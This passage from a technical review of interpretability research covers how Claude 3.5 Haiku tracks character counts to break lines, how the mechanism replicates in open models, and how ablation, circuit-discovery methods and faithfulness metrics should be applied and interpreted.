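This score is highest when exactly d characters remain, for any line width. If the codes were straight, the head would in effect multiply i by k, and that product doesn't peak at any particular distance from the limit.

However, a single circle would distinguish nearby character counts poorly. If 150 characters made one full turn, being off by eight characters would lower the score by only about 6 per cent. Extra dimensions let the curve bend more sharply, which narrows the score's peak.

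### Heads that detect the limit

Haiku stores the width of each line at the newline that ends it, using a partly different set of heads to count the characters. It is not known how the model combines the widths of several lines into one. It might use the longest width or an average that favours recent lines.

Gurnee and colleagues use the term "boundary heads" for the heads that compare the count with the width. A boundary head attends from the current token to the previous newline most strongly when the count is slightly below the width. To see why, they passed the probe directions for each count and each width through the head's weights. This raised the cosine similarity of the best-matching count and width directions from about 0.25 to close to 1, with each count matching a slightly larger width. A random head in the same layer showed almost no such pattern.

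Each boundary head therefore roughly performs a midpoint test on the count, centered at k − d. The test's half-width is fixed, as it is for the Qwen neurons that respond when two numbers are close together.

Claude 3.5 Haiku needs more than one head to measure the remaining space. The first boundary head, for example, gives similar outputs for 5 and 17 characters remaining. Its output changes most between 0 and 10 characters and between 15 and 20, while a second head's output changes most between 10 and 20 and a third's between 5 and 15. The sum of their outputs places the distances evenly along a curve in two dimensions.

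### Deciding whether the next word fits

About a third of the way through the network, features respond to the approaching limit regardless of the next word. Later features also depend on that word's length. Some become active only when the most likely next word is too long, and raise the probability of a newline, while others become active when the word just fits, and lower it. In the aluminum example, the most influential feature is one that raises the probability of a newline, and its two strongest inputs are a feature for the word "aluminum" and a feature for the approaching limit.

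About 90 per cent of the way through the network, Claude 3.5 Haiku represents the space left on the line and the length of the next word in nearly perpendicular subspaces. In the sum of these two representations, a linear boundary separates words that fit from words that don't. On real text, this boundary has an AUC of 0.91, so it ranks a place where the line should break above one where it shouldn't 91 per cent of the time. Some of the errors come from wrong predictions of the next word.

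This account is incomplete for words that span several tokens. Haiku also doesn't seem to add up the probabilities of all the words too long to fit and assign that total to the newline. Its predictions at the end of a line differ considerably from its predictions for the same text without line breaks.

If a line ends with eight characters to spare, the next word must have been too long to fit. Haiku has features that record how much space was left. The model could use the remaining space as an upper bound on the next word's length before a line break and as a lower bound after one. These bounds apply at different tokens, so the model never has to combine them into an interval check.

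### Changing the count inside the model

To test whether Haiku uses the curve, Gurnee and colleagues removed the subspace that contains it from one early layer. The model's predictions became much worse where the next token was a newline, but changed little elsewhere. As a control, they removed a random subspace of the same size. Removing the two-dimensional subspace that represents the remaining space had the same selective effect. They show the size of these effects only in charts.

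The researchers also changed the count in the aluminum example. At the last two tokens, in three early layers, they subtracted the average activation for the true count and added the average for another count. With a width of 50 and a word that needs 10 characters, an exact mechanism should stop predicting a newline when the count is 40 or less. Changing only the six dimensions of the count subspace was enough to change the line-break prediction. Changing the two dimensions that represent the space left on the line also changed it.

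These swaps avoid a problem with the Alpaca experiment, because the researchers did not train them to produce a particular answer. But the researchers report them for only one prompt, whereas the Alpaca scores come from 1,000 test pairs. The averages also differ in anything that tends to rise with the character count, such as the number of tokens on the line. Comparing lines with the same number of characters but different numbers of tokens would separate the effect of character count from that of token count.

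### Prompts that mislead the model

The counting heads normally attend from one newline to the previous one. In a git diff, a listing of changes to a file, they sometimes attend to the marker "@@" instead, as if the line started there. Gurnee and colleagues put "@@" into the aluminum prompt without changing the line's length. This made the heads attend to the marker as well as the newline, and it disrupted Haiku's newline prediction.

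The control experiment used 180 two-character strings in the same positions. Most lowered the newline's probability moderately from 0.79, and the newline usually remained the top prediction. A few lowered it much more, and most of those were delimiters or other strings common in code. Strings that drew more attention from the counting heads tended to disrupt the prediction more. This is only a correlation. A direct test would be to stop the heads from attending to the string and check whether the newline prediction recovers.

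The marker also misled Haiku on questions about which of two lines was shorter. Its answer depended on how much text came after the "@@", as it would if the model had restarted its count there. The counting mechanism therefore seems to influence the model's explicit judgements of length as well as where it breaks lines.

### What others can check

Outsiders can't repeat most of this work because Haiku's weights are not public. They could try the misleading prompts, but the ablations, the swaps and the analysis of the boundary heads require access to the model's internals. Several groups have instead looked for the same mechanism in open models.

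T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026) used 1,000 documents wrapped at 150 characters. The table shows how well a linear probe decoded the count from each model's best layer, and how often the model predicted a line break where one belonged.

| Model | Best layer | R² of the probe | Line breaks predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 11 | 0.868 | 77.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 5 | 0.852 | 62.5% |
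| Pythia-160M | 3 | 0.744 | 36.1% |
| Pythia-410M | 6 | 0.724 | 63.8% |

A model can miss line breaks even when a probe can read its character count. The smaller Pythia model has the slightly better probe score but finds far fewer line breaks, so it probably has trouble with a later step or with working out the line width.

In Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-2-9B, the average activations rotate as the character count rises, completing a turn in about 155 characters. This nearly matches the line length in the experiment, which may be partly due to PCA, since it tends to turn any smooth path into waves that fit the path's length. Repeating the analysis with 80-character lines would show whether the period changes with line length. T-Tech did not test whether the models use this rotation.

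*Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (Todd, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) tests this in Llama-3.1-8B. Removing the three dimensions that hold most of the curve at layer 5 made the model's line breaks land much further from the right place. Removing three random dimensions had little or no effect. This reproduces the main ablation result in a model that anyone can download.

They then trained a small set of added weights to move the count towards an ideal helix, without training on the correct line breaks. The average error fell from 13.5 characters to 7.3, compared with 4.6 after ordinary training on line breaks. But when they copied the improved helix into the original model, the error fell only to 12.9, so most of the improvement must have come from other changes that the training made. Ordinary training gave a lower error even though its helix was much less regular.

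Determining the line width may be the bigger problem. When the original model had only one to three earlier lines, its error averaged 32.9 characters, and a more accurate count of the current line would not help it determine how wide the lines should be.

None of these results shows that an open model has boundary heads like Haiku's. The closest evidence is in *A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks* (Dunefsky, Gurnee and Ameisen, 2026), which describes components in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct that compare the current position with a target length, for example when the model has to write a sentence of exactly twelve words. The paper reports the same geometric pattern as the earlier work on a frontier model.

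### Curved and straight codes compared

Haiku compares the count with the width by rotating curves. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct also represents numbers along a curve, but Hindupur and colleagues found that it compares them using straight directions. The two studies differ in several ways that could explain the different findings.

| | Line breaks in Haiku | Larger number in Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the numbers | Counted from the text | Written in the prompt |
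| Result needed | How much space is left | Which number is larger |
| Precision tested | Within a few characters | Numbers at least 10 apart |
| Components that compare | Attention heads | MLP neurons |
| How researchers found the code | Features and PCA | PCA and trained swaps (DAS) |

The model family is unlikely to be the whole explanation, since Qwen3-8B has a curved code for character counts. Further evidence comes from Qwen3-4B, where Bassi and Tomar found that some attention heads rearrange the code for a line's indentation while keeping the levels in order, as Haiku's heads do with character counts. The heads mentioned earlier that rearrange written numbers do not keep them in order. This suggests that the kind of quantity matters, although Bassi and Tomar did not test whether the model's answers depend on either code.

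Stating the limit in the prompt also seems to make little difference. Dunefsky and colleagues found that Llama uses the same countdown components for stated and inferred target lengths. But the model has to count its current position in both cases, so their result doesn't show whether it treats counted numbers differently from written ones.

The tasks also require different results, which may matter more. Finding the larger of two numbers requires only their order, which a weighted sum of two straight codes provides. To break a line, a model must work out how much space is left and then compare it with the length of a word. Even so, Haiku's last step looks much like Qwen's, because it adds two nearly perpendicular codes and separates the cases with a flat cut. These codes are only moderately curved and cover just 1 to about 15 characters. A single model can evidently use strongly curved codes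 for one comparison and flatter ones for the next.

Another possible explanation is that straight directions are enough for numbers at least 10 apart, while closer numbers depend on the curve or on separate digits. Qwen can also choose correctly between neighbours such as 61 and 62, but the patching experiments left out such close pairs.

The difference in methods may also make the contrast look larger than it is. The Qwen researchers looked for single directions that could change the answer, whereas the Haiku researchers changed six dimensions at once and did not report how much of the effect one direction would have had. Researchers could test this by running both experiments in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, applying the same patches along one direction and along the whole curve, both on wrapped text and on pairs of written numbers that differ by only one or two.

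## What ablation shows about necessity and completeness

Most of the experiments so far copied a state into a model to see whether the answer changed. A successful copy shows that the state is sufficient to change the answer, but the model might still answer correctly without the component that normally holds it. The freezing test on twelve Qwen neurons left that possibility open. To test necessity, researchers remove a component and check which errors follow. Nobody appears to have published such a test of a two-sided check. The evidence here comes from one-sided comparisons and other tasks, though it is possible to work out which errors a damaged interval check should make.

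Swapping a value into a neuron and ablating the neuron can give opposite results. Suppose two neurons each hold the result of the lower-bound check, and later layers need only one of them. If both hold the wrong value, swapping the correct value into either one restores the right answer, but in a normal run, ablating either one changes nothing. If later layers need both, ablating either one breaks the check, while correcting only one fixes nothing. Alpaca seems to hold its lower-bound result at more than one position, so ablating one of them might have little effect even though swaps there work well.

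### Three ways to remove a component

Zero ablation, mean ablation and resample ablation (which uses the component's value on another prompt) can cause opposite errors. Suppose one number in the network, A, is 1 when a price passes the lower-bound check and 0 when it fails, and later layers treat any value above 0.5 as a pass. If the lower bound is 1.30 and prices are spread evenly from 0.00 to 9.99, 87 per cent of prices pass this check, so the average of A is 0.87.

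| Ablation | New value of A | Resulting errors |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | No for prices inside the range |
| Mean | 0.87 | Yes for prices below 1.30 |
| Resample, from a price of 0.90 | 0 | No for prices inside the range |
| Resample, from a price of 9.50 | 1 | Yes for prices below 1.30 |

A network could also store a fail as −1 and a pass as 1, with the threshold at 0. Zero ablation would then set the value exactly at the threshold, which indicates neither a pass nor a fail.

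Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, prefer resampling, because replacing a component's output with zeros or an average can put the model in a state far from any it normally reaches, and it may then fail even if the component was unimportant. But on two tiny transformers built to run a known program, their circuit search did badly with resampling and recovered the circuit perfectly with zeros.

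### The errors a broken check should make

Resampling lets the researcher choose which way an interval check fails. The table shows the answers the two-check algorithm predicts in each region, with errors in bold.

| Intervention | Price below L | Price inside | Price above U |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | Yes | No |
| Lower-bound check forced to pass | **Yes** | Yes | No |
| Lower-bound check forced to fail | No | **No** | No |
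| Upper-bound check forced to pass | No | Yes | **Yes** |
| Upper-bound check forced to fail | No | **No** | No |

Ablating a component shows which bound it checks only if the ablation forces that check to pass. If the check is forced to fail, the model answers No to every amount, whichever bound the component checks. Removing a component that merely makes the model more likely to answer Yes would have the same effect. One-sided questions could separate these cases. Without its lower-bound component, the model should do badly on "more than 1.30 dollars" and normally on "less than 8.55 dollars", provided it uses the same components for one-sided questions.

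False Yes answers both below and above the range suggest that the component does something both checks rely on, such as reading the price, or that removing it damages the model generally. Testing the model on unrelated questions would help distinguish these explanations, since general damage should affect those answers too.

Other algorithms would produce different errors when altered. If a network multiplies x − L by U − x, making the first factor negative causes false No answers inside the range and false Yes answers above it. With the midpoint test, raising the midpoint by 1.00 would move the accepted range from 1.30–8.55 to 2.30–9.55, so the model would wrongly reject prices from 1.30 to 2.29 and wrongly accept prices from 8.56 to 9.55. Widening the half-width by 0.50 would cause false Yes answers on both sides, but only within 50 cents of a bound. Errors on both sides are therefore stronger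 evidence of general damage when they also occur far from the bounds.

Alpaca already gets about 15 per cent of prompts wrong, so the ablation's effect is best measured by how much the error rate rises in each region. Each region needs enough prompts to measure this rise, which should be larger than the rise from removing a random component of the same kind.

### Selective damage in other tasks

In arithmetic, the damage from removing an attention head can depend on the operation. *Interpreting Arithmetic Mechanism in Large Language Models through Comparative Neuron Analysis* (2024) zeroed each of the 1,024 attention heads in Llama-7B, a model of the same size and shape as Alpaca, and measured accuracy on 1,600 arithmetic questions. For 976 heads, accuracy fell by no more than 2 per cent. Removing head 22 in layer 17 cut overall accuracy from 74.8 to 53.4 per cent, and addition from 96.8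 to 42.9 per cent. Removing head 19 in layer 14 cut overall accuracy to 62.7 per cent but left addition at 92.5 per cent. If the four operations had equal numbers of questions, this second removal lowered accuracy on the other three by about 15 points on average.

A large drop doesn't by itself show that a component belongs to a particular circuit. In *Architecture, Not Scale*, Venkatesh (2026) removed single heads from Qwen2.5 models on the name-completion task. In the 1.5-billion-parameter model, removing the most important head changed the average score difference between the right and wrong names from 1.368 to −1.030, so the model favoured the wrong name. Removing a random head from the middle layers did no damage, and Venkatesh takes this as confirmation that the effect is specific to the circuit.

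But the most important head is in the first layer, where attention also proved essential for recalling facts. In that model, two sets of keys and values serve all twelve heads in a layer, so removing one set disrupts half of them. Removing one set in the first layer cut the model's accuracy on facts to 1.7 per cent. Damage this early may ruin both tasks because later layers lose information they need for almost everything. Another first-layer head would therefore be a fairer control than one from the middle of the network.

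The closest parallel to an interval check is a logic task in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*. Sheng and Fu (2026) trained transformers to choose the next step in short proofs. Some proofs need only one rule, such as deriving "p and q" from p and q. Others combine rules, as in a proof of "(p and q) or r". For each combined task, they ablated the components in its circuit that were missing from the circuits for the single rules. In one model, accuracy on the combined tasks fell from at least 97.5 per cent to between 29.5 and 94 per cent, depending on the task. Accuracy on the single rules stayed at 99.5 per cent or above.

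A similar test could look for the part of a model that combines the two boundary checks. Removing that part should make the model worse at questions about the interval but not at questions about a single bound. However, there may be little to remove, because a network can answer every valid prompt correctly by adding A and B.

### Automated search on the year-span task

Researchers need to know which components to remove, and testing them by hand is slow. Some programs search for circuits automatically, and the year-span task in GPT-2 small, which involves checking a number against a lower bound, was an early test for them.

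Conmy and colleagues' program, ACDC, works backwards from the output, testing each component's incoming connections one at a time. It replaces the connection's value with the value from a corrupted prompt, in which the start year ends in 01. If this moves the output probabilities away from the full model's by less than a set threshold, ACDC removes the connection permanently. On the year-span task, it kept 68 of about 32,000 connections.

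The circuit that researchers had found by hand contains all 68 connections that ACDC selected, and ACDC recovered all five of the circuit's component types. These results don't show how many of the hand-found connections ACDC missed. Conmy and colleagues also warn that circuits found by hand probably include unnecessary connections and leave out some important ones.

ACDC has to run the model again for every connection it tests. A faster method, edge attribution patching (EAP), estimates all the effects from two forward passes and one backward pass. If a connection carries z on the normal prompt and z′ on the corrupted one, EAP estimates the effect of replacing it as

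(z′ − z) · ∇L,

where ∇L is the gradient of the loss with respect to the input of the receiving component, measured on the normal prompt. This is a poor estimate when the gradient is flat at that point but steep elsewhere. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, therefore introduced EAP-IG, which averages the gradient at several points between the corrupted and the normal input. They used five.

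EAP handles boundary checks poorly because they are flat almost everywhere. The soft step from the first section has a ramp from 0.80 to 1.30. When a normal price of 3.50 is replaced with a corrupted price of 0.50, the check falls from 1 to 0, a true change of −1. The slope at 3.50 is zero, so EAP estimates no change. Averaging the slope over 1.10, 1.70, 2.30, 2.90 and 3.50 gives 0.4, because only 1.10 lies on the ramp, where the slope is 2. Multiplying 0.4 by the price change of −3.00 gives −1.2, close to the true value. If the ramp were only one cent wide, all five points would miss it and the estimate would again be zero.

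On the year-span task, small circuits found with EAP-IG recovered about 0.1 more of the full model's performance than those found with EAP, on a scale where 1 is full recovery. Hanna and colleagues also found that EAP's circuits can reproduce the model's behaviour poorly even when their components overlap heavily with those of circuits found by hand. On a subject-verb agreement task, EAP's circuits failed completely until they had about 1,000 connections, because smaller ones lacked a single important connection, from the token embeddings to the first MLP, which the other methods scored highly.

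### What a faithfulness score measures

Faithfulness is the share of the model's behaviour that remains when researchers ablate everything outside the circuit, but there are several ways to calculate that share. The original GPT-2 study's figure of 89 per cent is simply the circuit's probability difference divided by the full model's (72.7/81.7). Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov instead use

(m − b′)/(b − b′),

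where m is the circuit's score, b is the full model's score on normal prompts and b′ is its score on corrupted ones. If b′ were −40 per cent, the same circuit would be 93 per cent faithful. The difference is larger for weak circuits. One with a probability difference of zero would score 0 by the first formula and 33 per cent by the second.

In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) argued that a circuit's faithfulness score is sensitive to seemingly minor changes in how researchers ablate the rest of the model, so the score depends on those choices as well as on the circuit. Mueller and colleagues likewise point out that the corrupted prompt largely defines the task. In name completion, if researchers replace a name with a random one, the task becomes choosing the right name over a random one.

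For an interval check, poorly chosen corrupted prompts could hide one of the two bound checks. If every normal prompt has a price inside the range, such as 3.50, and every corrupted prompt has a price above it, such as 9.50, the lower-bound check passes in both runs, so replacing its result changes nothing. A circuit without that check could be 100 per cent faithful on these prompts and still output Yes for a price below the range, such as 0.90. The test needs corrupted prices on both sides of the range, and also corrupted bounds.

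A faithful circuit can also leave out components that push the model towards wrong answers. Conmy and colleagues found that ACDC tends to miss such components. Removing them can even raise faithfulness above 1, because the circuit then does better than the full model. Mueller and colleagues therefore use two scores, both measured over many circuit sizes. If f is the faithfulness of a circuit that keeps a proportion k of the connections, they are

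CPR = ∫ f dk and CMD = ∫ |1 − f| dk.

A circuit with f = 1.2 improves the first score, which rewards good performance, but counts as an error of 0.2 in the second, which rewards matching the model. A researcher would need the second score to explain why Alpaca gets some prices wrong.

### Several circuits for one task

A faithful circuit may not describe a single mechanism. In *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) first searched Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for separate circuits for addition and for remembering which object is in which box. Neither circuit worked on the other task (faithfulness of −0.17 and 0.12). When they mixed the two sets of prompts, the search returned a single circuit with a faithfulness of 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on the boxes. A reader couldn't tell from those scores that the circuit contains two mechanisms.

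They then varied the wording, complexity or subject matter within four tasks and found a circuit for each version. In 43 of 136 pairs of versions, each circuit worked on the other version. In 86 pairs, only one circuit did, and in 7, neither did. A one-way result could mean that one mechanism includes the other or that the two only partly overlap.

The same procedure could help distinguish algorithms for the price task. A researcher would look for one circuit using prices inside and below the range, and another using prices inside and above it. If the model uses two separate checks, each circuit should do badly on the other circuit's prompts, because it can omit the check whose result never varied in its own. If the model uses the midpoint test, the two circuits should be largely interchangeable. Splitting the prompts by whether the units digit determines the answer would show whether the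 model needs extra components for ties.

Claims that two models share a circuit need similar care. Sheng and Fu selected the ten most important attention heads in each of two versions of their model, one of which had most of its weights set to zero. They divided the number of heads on both lists by the number on at least one, and got an average overlap of 0.666. However, many heads had equal scores, and the program had broken ties by the order in which it listed the heads. When they broke ties at random, the overlap fell to 0.028, so nearly all of the apparent similarity came from the order of the list.

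*Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi et al., 2024) states circuit claims as statistical hypotheses to make them more rigorous. It tests whether a circuit preserves the model's behaviour, whether the behaviour depends on that circuit, and whether the circuit contains unnecessary parts. Circuits deliberately built into a model matched the ideal on these tests, while circuits found in trained transformers did so to varying degrees. The results still depend on the choice of prompts, because if the lower-bound check passes on every prompt in the dataset, a circuit without that check would still preserve the behaviour.

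Completeness is harder to test than faithfulness. One method is to remove the same parts from the circuit and the full model and compare the results, since a complete circuit should respond as the model does. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov note that this takes a lot of computation and that it is unclear which parts to remove. For the price task, one sensible choice is to force each check to pass or fail and compare the errors region by region.

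### Self-repair

McGrath and colleagues (2023) found in *The Hydra Effect* that when they ablated one attention layer in a language model, another layer compensated. Suppose that, for a price of 0.90, a model scores No 3 points above Yes, and the lower-bound component contributes 4 points to that lead. Removing the component should put Yes ahead by 1 point. But if later layers compensate by adding 2.5 points to No, the model's answer is still No, by 1.5 points, and the ablation produces no error.

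To detect this, researchers can remove the component while holding later layers at their normal values, then repeat the ablation with those layers free to respond. In this example, No's lead would be −1 in the first case and 1.5 in the second, and the difference of 2.5 is the repair. Measuring only a component's direct contribution to the output misses effects that pass through later layers. *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability* (2026), a study of sign errors in mathematics, found late attention heads in a Gemma model that contributed nothing directly, yet removing them changed the scores through the MLPs that followed.

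In the same study, zeroing all the attention heads in layer 77 of a Qwen model at once corrected none of the sign errors in sets of 44 and 147 cases. The study concludes that this layer's attention does not carry the wrong sign. That is reasonable, but the ablation alone can't rule out that later layers restored the error.

An ability that survives ablation is not always evidence of self-repair. When Venkatesh removed the attention heads of two important layers from the smallest Qwen2.5 model, the model kept 12.7 per cent of its accuracy on facts. He suggests that it has a partial backup pathway, but that pathway may have contributed all along. To show that it compensates, one would have to show that its output changes when those heads are removed.

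GPT-2 didn't compensate for losing its year-span circuit when the original study replaced the whole circuit's values with those from 01 prompts. But this replacement gives later layers a plausible wrong year instead of no year, so a backup mechanism that responds only to missing information might not have activated.

### Why 9.11 can seem larger than 9.8

Ablation can also improve a comparison. In 2024, the research group Transluce reported that switching off neurons tied to dates and Bible verses changed a Llama model's answers on whether 9.8 or 9.11 is larger. These neurons plausibly interfere with the comparison, since 11 September comes after 8 September and verse 9:11 comes after verse 9:8. If so, removing them does little to identify the components that compare the numbers.

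*Even Heads Fix Odd Errors*, a later paper on the same question, tested attention instead of those neurons. It copied the output of all the attention heads in layer 10 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from a prompt format in which the model answers correctly to one in which it fails. This corrected the answer in all 1,000 trials, which shows that the output of these heads is sufficient to correct the error. Copying in the opposite direction always caused the error. The paper also claims that any eight even-numbered heads are enough to correct the answer and that odd-numbered heads never help.

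These results are weaker than they look, because the model always chose its most probable token, so repeating one question 1,000 times is close to running it once. The paper's claim about even-numbered heads is also hard to accept, because the numbering is largely arbitrary and the paper's results conflict. A chart shows each even head succeeding by itself, while the text says that seven or fewer always fail. Only two of the five decimal pairs tested produced the error in the failing format, and the repair worked on 9.8 against 9.11 but not on 10.9 against 10.11.

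The model's answers on the other three pairs don't fit simple explanations of the error. In the failing format, it correctly compared 8.7 with 8.12, 7.85 with 7.9 and 3.4 with 3.25. If it compared the digits after the point as whole numbers, as *Numeracy in Large Language Models* suggests, it should have got all three wrong. If it read the numbers as dates, it should have got the first and third wrong. The fame of 11 September might explain why 9.11 is different, but not why 10.11 also causes an error. A better test would switch off the date neurons and the verse neurons separately on many pairs, including pairs such as 9.8 and 9.45 that can't both be dates. It would then compare the effects with those of switching off equal numbers of random neurons.
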